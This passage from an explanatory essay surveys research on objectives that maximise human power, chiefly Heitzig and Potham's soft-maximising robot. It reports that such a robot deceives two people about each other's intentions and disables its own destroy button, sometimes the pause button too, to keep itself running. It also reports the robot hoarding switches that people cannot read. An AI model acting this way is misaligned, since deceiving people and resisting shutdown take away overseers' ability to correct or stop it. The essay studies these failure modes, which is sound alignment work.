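- In the toy example, Turner wrote the manipulative actions into the rules by hand. In a real system, any kind of manipulation that the designers forgot to define would be available to the AI.

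Turner replied that he was offering a measurement, not a solution. This answers the objections about optimization but not the one about bad options, because a score of 166 bits poorly describes people's control if the choices are useless. One commenter suggested weighting the changes by how much people would want them, and thought that non-obstruction, Turner's test of whether people could still get what they want after changing their minds, captured more of what matters.

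### Making human power the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) base the agent's entire objective on what people are able to do. The agent has no other task and forms no beliefs about what anyone currently wants. It uses a model of how people would behave if they had various goals, and it tries to keep as many of those goals as possible within their reach.

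A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. Let C_g be the probability that she would achieve goal g, given her mistakes and the robot's own policy. Her power in bits is

log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

with ζ above 1, usually 2. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, she has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The exponent makes reliable options count for more.

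The robot then combines everybody's power in a way that favors the least powerful. With the recommended settings, no amount of extra power for someone who already has at least one bit can make up for reducing another person from one bit to none. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows why the number of people matters. In its gridworlds, assistants trained to increase one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's.

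A "soft" maximizer usually takes the actions that score best but sometimes takes others. Heitzig and Potham want this because the metric will surely miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the metric could sacrifice those aspects.

### What such a robot would do

Most of the behavior that Heitzig and Potham derive is desirable. The robot limits the number of options it offers. If a noisily rational person with β = 0.5 chooses from k options, each serving a different goal, her power peaks at k = (e^(1/β) − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about six options. Her power is 1.1 bits with six options and −1.1 bits with a hundred, because with so many she usually picks the wrong one. The robot also makes binding promises about how it will respond to her commands, follows social norms such as driving on the usual side of the road, and generally divides resources equally.

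The robot also asks its user to confirm, but only a limited number of times, because a goal she can never get carried out adds nothing to her power. In the 2025 analysis, a robot whose user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time asks her to confirm twice before it obeys. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also counts the delay in the round that succeeds, and with the same numbers the robot asks only once.

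Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, without ever learning where she wanted to go.

The robot's objective also has less welcome results. A robot that opens boxes of switches gives people the switches whose labels they can read and keeps the rest. Most are labelled only for robots, so it ends up with more power than the people it serves. The robot may also deceive people. In one example, each of two people does best by cooperating if she expects the other not to. If their beliefs are accurate, one reaches her goal for certain and the other reaches hers with probability 1/3. If the robot makes each believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each reaches her goal with probability 3/4, an outcome the robot's objective favors.

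### Why it keeps the pause button and not the destroy button

The robot's treatment of its own off switches is most relevant to oversight. Heitzig and Potham give it a pause button, whose effect the human can undo, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. The robot can enable or disable either one. Suppose she can effectively reach 100 goals with the robot's help and x without it. Enabling the pause button adds one goal to her total, since she might want the robot paused, and enabling the destroy button adds another.

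With one person and the settings in the example, the robot's score at each step is −1 divided by the number of goals. When x is 50, enabling the destroy button as well as the pause button changes the score from −1/101 to −1/102, a gain of about 0.0001 per step. If the person presses the destroy button, the score drops permanently to −1/50, a loss of about 0.01 per step, or about 1 in total when γ is 0.99. If there is a 1% chance per step that she presses it, the expected loss is about 0.01 per step, a hundred times the gain. The robot therefore disables the destroy button, and Δ is negative.

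The robot usually leaves the pause button on, because a pause is temporary and she can end it. In the same example, with a 1% chance per step of each button being pressed, the robot would disable both only if x were about 1 or less, meaning that she could do almost nothing without it. It would keep the destroy button only if she were very unlikely to press it and hardly needed the robot. At a 0.1% chance per step, x would have to be at least 92. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a more general version of this, in which the robot usually enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, but disables the pause button too if she would press either one too often or depends too heavily on the robot.

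The robot reasons as the parcel machine did, though with a kinder objective, and again it learns nothing from a press about whether it is doing harm. The objective counts her power over the robot as one goal among a hundred, but the main purpose of that power is to protect the other ninety-nine if the robot goes wrong. A robot that is certain it increases her power gives no value to this protection. The more helpful the robot believes it is, the less willing it is to let her get rid of it, even though its belief could be mistaken.

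Heitzig and Potham are not sure that refusing destruction is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when doing so leaves people with more power by their measure. To reduce people's dependence on the system and protect them if it fails, they suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will turn into an agent that acts at random or even minimizes human power. This might also help with the refusals, since it would presumably give the destroy button some value as a safeguard, much as uncertainty about the human's utility does in the off-switch game.

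Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. A robot that scores higher when it believes people are powerful might learn a model of the world that overstates their power, and somebody has to decide who counts as human. Soft maximization, which lets a robot sometimes take inferior actions, is also dangerous because it gives every action some probability. Heitzig and Potham consider boxes in which a growing share of the switches would destroy the world. Past a certain point, the robot does best to stop opening boxes, but it may still open another one by mistake.
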